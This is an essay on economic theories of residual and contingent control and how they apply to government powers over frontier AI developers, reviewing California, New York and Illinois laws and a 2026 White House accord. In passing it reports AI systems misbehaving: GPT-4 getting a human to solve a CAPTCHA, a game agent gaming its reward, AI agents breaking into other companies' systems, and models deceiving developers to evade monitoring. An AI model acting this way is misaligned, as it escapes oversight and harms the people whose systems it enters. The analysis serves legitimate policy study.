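# Government Powers over AI Developers When the Danger Cannot Be Described in Advance

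## Why some powers must be left open

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and computer code, answer questions in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Many laws identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, because an authority can count operations more easily than it can measure ability.

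Governments have begun to give themselves powers over AI developers. Some let an official demand information or delay a model's release. Others cover a developer's internal use of a model, whether or not it is ever released, and a few proposals would temporarily put someone else in charge of the company. Legislators have to write such a power before anyone needs it, when neither they nor the developer knows what the next model will be able to do. If they list only the dangers they know, the power will not cover any they missed, but if they list none, an official can use it against a company for reasons that have little to do with danger.

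In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker recruited online to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. No AI law then in force mentioned such an act. The legal scholar Noam Kolt counts the episode among the field's surprises. Kolt found that American and European regulatory proposals of the period dealt mostly with immediate harms and said little about general-purpose systems. Kolt also gives reasons to expect more surprises. Testers find only the abilities they test for, and new abilities can appear abruptly. One model went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them with near-perfect accuracy merely because it was trained for longer.

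The second half of the problem is that AI developers have limited reason to pay for safeguards, because, as Kolt points out, they do not bear the cost of harms spread thinly across society. The developer therefore knows the most about a model but does not lose the most if it goes wrong. Economists have spent forty years studying situations that combine an unforeseeable event with a conflict over who should decide when it comes, though mostly with suppliers and investors in mind.

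### Incomplete contracts and residual control

Nobody writes a complete contract, which would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, began from the cost of listing everything and divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties spell out, and residual rights, which cover whatever is left. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and then learns something that makes another print run profitable. If the contract has no clause on a second run, whoever owns the press has the right to decide on it.

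On this view, ownership is the residual control right. Owners may do anything with an asset except what they have signed away or what the government or someone else has taken from them. A frontier developer owns its models, so where the law leaves a gap, the developer decides. This can include whether to train a model further, whether to release it, and what to run inside the company overnight.

Grossman and Hart model this with two dates. At date 0 the managers of two firms sign a contract, and each manager i then makes an investment a_i that is too complex to describe in it. At date 1 the state of the world becomes known, and the owner of each firm chooses how to use its assets, q_1 and q_2. Manager i receives a benefit B_i[a_i, φ_i(q_1, q_2)], where φ_i combines the effects of both decisions on that manager. The contract cannot specify q_1 and q_2, but at date 1 the managers can see what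 is at stake and bargain over them. Since both have the same information and bargaining costs nothing, they always reach the efficient decision, whoever owns the firms. At date 1, ownership changes only how they divide the gain, but a manager who expects to lose most of it will invest less at date 0.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef on a luxury yacht who can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a rich customer would value at 240. The yacht's owner has the right to keep people off it, and changing only who holds that right changes the chef's decision. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer, so he expects a third of the 240, which is 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, expects half, which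 is 120, and learns it.

For Hart and Moore, residual control consists only of that right to exclude. The right also explains why owning a firm differs from being its customer. An owner can dismiss selected workers, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The same difference applies to government powers. Closing a company is too drastic for most occasions, so an official who can do only that has less usable power than one who can bar a particular model or manager.

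Residual control has a drawback that careful drafting cannot remove. Grossman and Hart observe that an owner who buys a supplier cannot make an enforceable promise to intervene only when intervention helps, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in enough detail. A legislature that reserves a broad power likewise cannot guarantee that future officials will use it only when it helps. Developers who expect arbitrary stops will invest less, and they may cut safety research that would have made a stop unnecessary.

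What a law can do about gaps depends partly on why they arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the explanations for gaps in contracts. People fail to think of every circumstance, and thinking and drafting cost money. Some events are too expensive to prove in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to have a third party with better information fill it later. One party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would give away a secret.

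Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then matched most of these explanations with reasons why designers misstate what they want from an AI system. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program circled the targets, scoring heavily but never finishing the race. The reward was right for the races its designers had pictured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such misspecification routine and largely unavoidable. Legislators writing a law on frontier models therefore cannot list the failures of a system whose own designers could not list them. A gap left deliberately for a better-informed third party to fill is the kind that most resembles a reserved power, a government power written now for use only if some later condition is met.

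### Control that moves when a signal appears

Giving one party residual control permanently is crude if the best person to decide depends on events. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied this problem in 1992 for an entrepreneur with an idea and an investor with money. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) simplifies their argument. The project yields cash, V, and private benefits, B, which only the entrepreneur enjoys, such as satisfaction from the work or a better reputation. An entrepreneur who gets a fraction θ of the cash wants to maximize B + θV, while the investor cares only about V. Neither aims to maximize B + V, the total benefit to both.

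Suppose the only decision left is whether to stop the project. Continuing gives the entrepreneur a private benefit of $100 but loses $200 in cash, and θ, the entrepreneur's share of the cash, is one tenth. The project should stop, and the investor would stop it, but the entrepreneur would continue because stopping saves them only $20 and gives up the $100. If the cash loss is $80 instead, the project should continue. The entrepreneur would continue it, but the investor, who gives no weight to the $100, would stop it. Neither should therefore hold control in both situations. Aghion and Bolton rank events by how much damage a decision based only on cash would do, then give the investor control where the damage is small and the entrepreneur control elsewhere. They set the cut-off where the investor just recovers the money put in.

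The parties choose what Hart calls a decision-making process, so they need not describe the decision itself in advance. They must still identify the event that transfers control, and a court must be able to verify that event.

Investors do write such contracts. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose study Hart reports, looked at 213 investments that 14 venture capital partnerships had made in 119 young companies. The contracts often tied control to measurable performance. An investor might gain a majority of votes or board seats if earnings fell below a set level, and would give up most control rights if the company did very well. However, in the theory behind these contracts, Aghion and Bolton's main result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition, as *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment* showed.

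Hart also noted that Kaplan and Strömberg did not find control passing to investors after success, although the theory allows for it, for instance when a company has outgrown its founder. He suggested that founders who expect to be dismissed after a good result have little reason to work towards one, and might even waste money to make a good year look bad. Many proposed triggers for AI raise the same problem, because a model that turns out to be far more capable than expected is both a commercial success and a cause for alarm. If a high score on a test of dangerous ability moves control to an official, the developer has a reason to test less thoroughly.

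### Formal authority and whoever has the information

Transferring the right to make a decision does not necessarily transfer control over what is decided. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and control over the decision real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less, and whose aims are not too far from the subordinate's, will usually approve what the subordinate proposes for fear of choosing something worse.

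In their model a principal learns the value of the possible projects with probability E, and an agent learns it with probability e. The principal's best project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth on average only a fraction α of that. Learning costs the principal g(E). When the principal has formal authority, the expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The first term covers cases in which the principal is informed and picks the best project. The second covers cases in which only the agent is informed and the principal approves the agent's choice. Suppose an official understands the matter one time in five and a developer understands it nine times in ten. The official then really decides in 20% of cases and the developer in 72%. In the remaining 8% neither understands the matter, and in the model nothing happens. Governments need to pay attention to these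 last cases because the law determines what "nothing" means. If the developer needs permission first, there is no release, but if the government must act to stop a release, it goes ahead.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate, including overload, urgency and multiple superiors. A small agency watching fast-moving companies alongside other agencies would face all three. If the two sides want sufficiently different things, the subordinate may also tell a superior with formal authority less than one without it, for fear of what the superior will do once well informed. A power to stop a model can therefore lead companies to report less of the information the agency needs to use that power.

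The economist Wouter Dessein found a similar split in the financing of new ventures. The less investors know relative to entrepreneurs, the more formal control they hold and the less they actually interfere. In Dessein's theory, entrepreneurs give up control partly to signal that their aims match the investor's. An AI developer could send such a signal by accepting outside control voluntarily, but not by obeying a statute that requires it. Dessein's finding is still a warning that when outsiders know little, sweeping powers on paper tend to go with weak powers in practice.

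### The objection that nobody needs to describe events

All of this assumes that people who cannot describe the future must write incomplete contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999) denied this in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They begin by noting that government mandates to agencies and courts mention almost none of the contingencies that may arise. But they argue that people ultimately care about what they gain and lose. If people can put probabilities on their possible gains and losses, they can write a contract in those terms and fill in the physical details once these are known. The parties then do as well as if they had been able to describe everything.

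Getting people to report gains and losses honestly is hard when no court can observe them. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), the published version of a Nobel lecture, explains one way to do it, using the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant. The mine's manager announces the cost of supplying the coal. The plant may accept the figure or challenge it by naming a lower one. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then chooses whether to supply at a price halfway between the two figures. Suppose the manager announces 100 and the plant names 60, so the halfway price is 80. A manager whose true cost is 60 gains 20 by supplying and does so, which shows that the announced cost was false, and the fine goes to the plant. A manager whose true cost is 100 would lose 20 and refuses, and the plant must pay a fine for the false challenge. The manager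 foresees this and reports the true cost from the start, so neither side needs ownership for protection.

Most of the replies concern the fine. When it falls due, the two parties would rather split the money than hand it to an outsider, and if they can always renegotiate, the device may fail. In 1999 Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, showed that it does fail when the parties are indifferent to risk and cannot use a third party. Maskin answered in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) that a random fine that averages zero still deters anyone who dislikes risk. Other economists found that the device breaks down if the parties' shared knowledge is even slightly imperfect. Eighteen years after the paper appeared, Hart knew of no contract that used such a mechanism, and concluded that people are not as rational as the theory requires. Maskin had partly conceded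 this in 2002, writing that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs.

That concession applies to most disputes over frontier models, because whether to stop a model depends largely on the probability of harm, which nobody can reliably forecast. Maskin and Tirole assume in their proof that both sides start with the same probabilities and later have the same knowledge of the true state of affairs, whereas a developer may go on knowing more than the government. They conjecture that the result would hold without either assumption, but each side would still need to forecast its own gains and losses. A fine large enough to match a catastrophe would also exceed what any company could pay. Drafters can still use half of the argument. They can define a trigger by consequences, such as a serious risk of many deaths, without describing how the deaths would occur. Such a trigger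 covers mechanisms that nobody has imagined, but somebody must still judge whether the risk exists.

### Where a government differs from an owner

The theory concerns contracts between two parties who both expect to gain, and who therefore look for the division of control that makes their joint gain largest. A statute, however, binds a developer without its agreement and does not compensate it for the control it loses. Nothing in this process pushes the division of control towards efficiency, so the fact that power is divided in a certain way is not evidence that the division is good.

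Officials also have different incentives from owners. Owners keep the profits of good decisions and bear at least part of the losses from bad ones. Officials have careers, budgets and political superiors to consider, and blame for a disaster may matter far more to them than the loss of a benefit that nobody saw. Hart's account of Aghion and Bolton includes a planner who weighs everything correctly, but Hart notes that this planner is only a construct and will never hold the authority. An argument for government control that relies on such an official is circular, because it assumes that the government will decide well.

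The largest difference is that the harm falls on people outside the contract. The closest work in the incomplete-contract literature is a 1997 study of prisons by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which Hart summarizes in the 2017 lecture. Governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail, but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can save money in those gaps by hiring cheap, unskilled staff, and society bears the harm. A government that runs the prison itself can forbid such hiring. But a private warden has more reason to find better ways of running the prison. The three economists concluded that private provision is hard to defend for maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most, and more defensible for halfway houses, where new ideas matter more.

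Frontier AI fits at neither end of that scale because the value of innovation and the possible harm are both very large. This is a reason to consider arrangements between permanent private and permanent public control. The next example shows how far one of them can go.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is running a model, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic. Continuing is worth 10 but has probability p of causing harm of 500. Stopping is right when the expected harm, 500p, exceeds 10, which happens when p is above 2%.

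The developer collects the whole benefit of 10 but bears only 2% of the harm of 500, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the harm has probability p, the developer's expected loss is 0.02 × 500p, or 10p. This can't exceed 10, so the developer never stops. An official who counts all of the harm but only 20% of the benefit compares 500p with 2 and stops the work whenever p exceeds 0.4%. The work should stop only when p exceeds 2%, because only then is the expected harm greater than the benefit. The official therefore stops too early when p is between 0.4% and 2%, while the developer continues even when p is above 2%.

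Suppose also that nine cases in ten are ordinary, with p at 1%, and one in ten is dangerous, with p at 10%. Continuing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 in an ordinary case and 10 − 50 = −40 in a dangerous one. A developer with permanent control always continues, for an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5 per case, while an official with permanent control always stops, for an average of 0. If an alarm sounds in every dangerous case and in no other, and control passes to the official only when it sounds, the average rises to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The developer and the official are as biased as before, but each now decides only the cases where their bias does no damage.

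Real alarms make mistakes. Let f be the share of ordinary cases in which the alarm sounds falsely and m the share of dangerous cases that it misses. The average value becomes 4.5(1 − f) − 4m. With 10% false alarms and 20% missed ones, it is 3.25, still far better than either permanent arrangement. With 50% of each, the alarm is no better than a coin toss, and the value falls to 0.25, which is worse than leaving the developer in charge. Moving control beats permanent developer control only if the alarm sounds at least 1.125 times as often in dangerous cases as in ordinary ones, which is a low bar. If the dangerous cases were worse, the bar would be lower still, because permanent developer control would do worse. But permanent official control would then become the better permanent arrangement, and moving control would have to beat that instead.

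If p in the dangerous cases rises to 50%, continuing one of them is worth 10 − 250 = −240, and the formula becomes 4.5(1 − f) − 24m.

| Who controls | Dangerous cases at 10% | Dangerous cases at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always | 0.5 | −19.5 |
| Official always | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect alarm moves control | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Alarm with 10% false, 20% missed | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| Alarm with 50% false, 50% missed | 0.25 | −9.75 |

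The alarm that looked good in the middle column is now worse than giving the official permanent control. It would be worth having only if it missed fewer than about 17% of the dangerous cases. So the argument for contingent control depends on how often the alarm misses dangerous cases, and if the developer's own staff supply the information, the developer partly controls that rate.

A more sensitive alarm misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so it matters how quickly mistaken stops are corrected. With the figures in the right-hand column, an alarm with a false-alarm rate of 40% and a miss rate of 5% has a value of 4.5 × 0.6 − 24 × 0.05 = 1.5. If a reviewer lifts mistaken stops, and only those, early enough to save 80% of the lost benefit, the benefit lost to false alarms falls from 1.8 to 0.36 and the value rises to 2.94. No reviewer would be so accurate in practice, but the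 faster someone can undo a mistaken stop, the more readily a law can allow stops.

Bargaining, which firms use to resolve such conflicts, would be difficult here. In a dangerous case at 10%, the developer gains 10 − 1 = 9 by continuing and everyone else expects to lose 49, so any payment between those figures could persuade the developer to stop. But the public cannot easily organize to make the offer, and a developer that earned money from danger would have reason to create more of it. In an ordinary case with the official in charge, the official sees a net loss of 3 from continuing and the developer sees a gain of 9.9. Two firms could settle this with a payment of 4 or 5, but paying an official would be bribery. The initial allocation of control is therefore much harder to change than it is in the theory, which gives legislators more reason to get it right.

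### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. Drafters fix the content of a rule in advance, as with a duty to notify an agency before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. With a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, someone works out the content later from the facts of each case.

Under a rule, a developer knows where it stands, officials have little room for abuse, and anyone can check compliance. But a rule covers only what its drafters had in mind, companies can arrange their affairs to stay just outside it, and a number that tracked danger when the law passed may later stop doing so. A standard can cover unforeseen cases, but nobody is sure what it requires until an official or a judge decides, and that decision may come too late to help or be a bad one. If the alarm in the example is a rule, it will tend to miss new dangers. If it is a standard,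 it will be wrong as often as the person who applies it.

Economic theory helps explain why vague terms persist even where the stakes are high enough to justify paying for precise ones. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes recent work by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who separate the cost of drafting distinctions from the cost of proving a breach later. If a contract has ten levels of performance, a drafter who adds an eleventh must distinguish it from all the others, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of levels. The new level adds very little value because it matters only in a narrow band of cases. Even very small drafting costs therefore make some vagueness the best choice. In their theory, the cost of proof does not have this effect, however large it is, because it arises only for what actually happens.

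Rinehart doubts that AI could make drafting cheap enough for contracts to become nearly complete, partly because parties would still need evidence that a court accepts. Laws on frontier models face a more basic problem, because cheap drafting helps only with contingencies that somebody can imagine. Even with cheap drafting, a 2022 statute would not have mentioned the CAPTCHA episode unless a person or program had first thought of it.

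Legislators can, however, leave some parts of a power open and define the rest precisely. Nobody can foresee the danger or, to some degree, the remedy. But legislators can specify the other parts as they would in any other law, including which office holds the power, how soon a judge must hear the developer, and how many days an order lasts. Leaving those parts vague doesn't help the government deal with unknown dangers, and it makes it easier for an official to use the power for something else.

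### Five questions to put to any such power

The first question is what triggers the power, meaning what condition must hold before anyone may use it. The trigger can be an event, such as an accident or a test result, or a judgment, such as an official's finding of serious risk. A reporting trigger only obliges a developer or an examiner to inform the government within a set time, so the government gains information but no control. In each case, it matters who produces the signal, what that party could lose from it, and how the trigger would apply to a failure that nobody has described.

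It also matters who holds the power. Control may stay with the developer, perhaps under a safety framework, the developer's own document on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It may also pass to an official, a judge or an appointed manager. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies here, since a holder without technical staff or access to the model might do no more than approve what others propose. Bias matters too, because the holder's private reasons to continue or stop determine which mistakes will be common.

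The third element of a power is the action it permits. Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) defines a decision right as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. The size of that set varies widely. An emergency order temporarily stops or restricts the development, release or internal use of a model. A licence condition is a duty attached to permission to operate, and a regulator may be able to change it later. A step-in right lets someone temporarily run all or part of a company or facility. A narrow set of permitted actions limits abuse but may exclude the only action that would help.

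Review concerns who checks the official's decision and, above all, when. Requiring a judge to approve an order beforehand prevents some mistaken orders but delays every justified one. If review comes afterwards, the official can act at once, but the developer suffers the effects of any mistake until the hearing. The reviewer needs information as much as the official does, and a reviewer who has to rely on the official's account of a technical danger may have formal authority but little practical ability to check the decision.

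The last question is when a stop order should expire. If it ends on a fixed date unless renewed, the government has to produce new evidence to extend it. If it lasts until the danger has passed, the burden falls on the developer, who may have to prove that a model is safe when nobody knows how. The power itself can also expire, so that the legislature has to reconsider what it left open once it knows more about the models.

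## State laws and the White House Accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report dangers and accidents to the state, but no official can use these laws to stop a model. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump that has no legal force. Under the three laws and the accord, the developer keeps the residual control right. The government gains only information, so it matters a great deal what a developer must report and when.

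### Three nearly identical laws

California acted first. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature tried to put this advice into law with SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, called the weaker sequel to the vetoed bill. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

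New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the three laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

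The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but in each state only large ones can be fined for failing to report, so smaller ones face no penalty under these laws.

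The three states also define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
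- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figures for deaths and damage define the danger by its consequences, but the list of behaviours narrows the definition. Suppose engineers supervise a model that helps run a chemical plant, and its bad advice causes an explosion that kills 60 people. The definition excludes this risk because the model did not help to make a weapon, act without oversight or evade control. Most unexpected dangers would be covered only if they counted as evading control. The word "foreseeable" could exclude other risks. Courts often ask only whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, but a developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a truly new kind of failure.

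### What a developer must report

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are death or injury resulting from the developer losing control of a model, or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is the only kind that must be reported before anyone has been harmed.

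This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Under SB 53, a break-in is not a critical safety incident if it injures nobody, does less than $1 billion of damage and involves no deception of the developer. On 18 September, less than nine months after the law took effect, Newsom ordered a state agency to convene experts to recommend changes to it within two months. One proposal was to count loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026).

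New York's original definition of a reportable event was broader than California's. The version signed in December 2025 would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists examples, including a model acting without a user's request and unauthorized access to its weights. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's wording. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, also counts serious harm to property or the environment.

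California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer in California might delay its deadline by investigating slowly, and so "discovering" the incident later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

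Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. Officials can then learn something about models that the public may never see. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the responsible office must agree to it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
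|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

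The public will learn much less than officials will. The incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and California will publish only an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Johnson (2025) pointed out on the news site CalMatters that people will not find out which models were involved.

### When a definition goes out of date

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the yearly review addresses which companies the law applies to but omits the definition that caused trouble first. Officials in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029. In all three states the legislature must pass any change,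 and Congress could override the laws.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives New York's office one way to move faster. The office may consider adding reporting or publication duties by rule if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to require reports of break-ins that injure nobody. This is a residual control right over information, but not over the models themselves.

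New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This requirement is weaker than a licence. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the statute does not let the office refuse a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement, with yearly renewal.

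### The developer's own framework

The three laws require each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. None of them contains a safety test that a model must pass. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it deals with the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. In California the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

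The legislatures have thus deliberately left gaps for a better-informed party to fill, but here that party is the company the law is meant to control. A developer's published framework still has some legal force, because the state attorney general can sue for a penalty if the developer breaks it. But precise promises are easier to break, and breaches of them are easier to prove. A developer that promises to suspend internal use when a model scores above 60% on a named test takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to consider appropriate measures.

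A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No official has to approve the change, and none of the laws sets a standard for the justification. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to suspend internal use of a model that reaches that 60% score, and a model scores 65% on 1 March. The developer could raise the threshold to 80% on 2 March, keep using the model, and publish the change with its reasons on 1 April. The laws do not state whether the old promise still applies until publication, so an attorney general might argue that the developer broke its framework during March.

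Some restraints on rewriting remain. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, so they cannot invent a justification. California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation. New York's final law left out such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Critics can also see the change once it is published. These restraints make rewriting harder, but the developer keeps the right to do it.

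The fines are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large developer, and less than one day's sales at that level. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is about two days' sales. If suspending a model would delay a company's work by weeks, the fine alone is unlikely to change its decision.

### Audits in Illinois

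From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that no state had imposed before, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

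The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer that follows a weak framework can pass, and so can one that loosened its framework halfway through the year, as long as it published the change on time. An auditor who finds a serious problem can describe it and recommend improvements, but cannot order the developer to do anything.

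In California, by contrast, two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require any developer to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register, and that some may also seek state approval as independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess developers' safety practices. Newsom's order of 18 September asked the experts to consider placing such organizations inside frontier developers' laboratories.

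### The White House Accord

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Accord with Trump after a lunch at the White House. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
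2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The signatories agreed only that turning its steps into law later may make sense. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

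On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines for the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had a board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for settling the standards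 that the auditors will check.

The Accord also does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns.

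More importantly, none of the four layers specifies who may halt a model. The signatories promised to remedy any "issues", but did not define the term or decide whether a remedy could include delaying a release, stopping training or shutting a model down. The board committee comes closest to having this authority because it must ensure that problems get fixed, but its description does not give it the power to overrule the chief executive. The four layers also do not require anyone to inform the government, so an auditor could find a serious danger, report it to the committee and have no further duty under the Accord.

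State law could give these promises some force. A safety framework must already describe a developer's internal governance and its use of outside assessors, which are the subjects of the Accord's last three layers. If a company copies its commitments into its framework, breaking them becomes a violation that California's attorney general can pursue. The commitments would then bind the company until it rewrote the framework.

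### Whether information is enough

The argument for starting with information is that governments do not yet know enough to write good rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting development of a valuable technology. Aghion and Tirole's theory also supports starting with information, since formal powers are of little use to an official who understands little, and a developer may be more open with an agency that cannot stop it. Debates about licensing include a related argument that governments should build their own expertise first.

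Reports also burden companies less than orders to stop. A mistaken emergency order can set a company back months, while an unnecessary report takes some staff time, so a trigger for reporting can be far more sensitive than a trigger for stopping a model. The three states made little use of this advantage. Except in cases of deception, they require a report only after death, injury or catastrophic damage, which would be a high threshold even for an order to stop.

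Critics can reply that information comes too late if officials have no power to act on it. If a model escapes control and injures someone, a California official may read about it 15 days after the developer finds out. The official can then pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 leaves other legal powers intact, so the attorney general might ask a court for an order under an older law, but would have to find a suitable one and persuade a judge that it applied. New legislation takes even longer. California took about a year to enact SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047.

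In the previous section's invented example, the developer bore so little of the harm that better information would not have changed its decision. It gained 10 by continuing. With a 10% probability of a harm of 500, its expected loss would exceed that gain only if its share of the harm rose from 2% to above 20%. Lawsuits, lost customers and public anger could raise its share, but customers and the public cannot react to reports that the state keeps confidential.

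The break-ins of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. They gave a warning before any known catastrophe, and the companies' public disclosures helped bring about Newsom's order and the Accord. But Newsom's experts could only make recommendations, and the Accord left the decision to stop a model with the companies whose agents had broken in.

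## The EU AI Act

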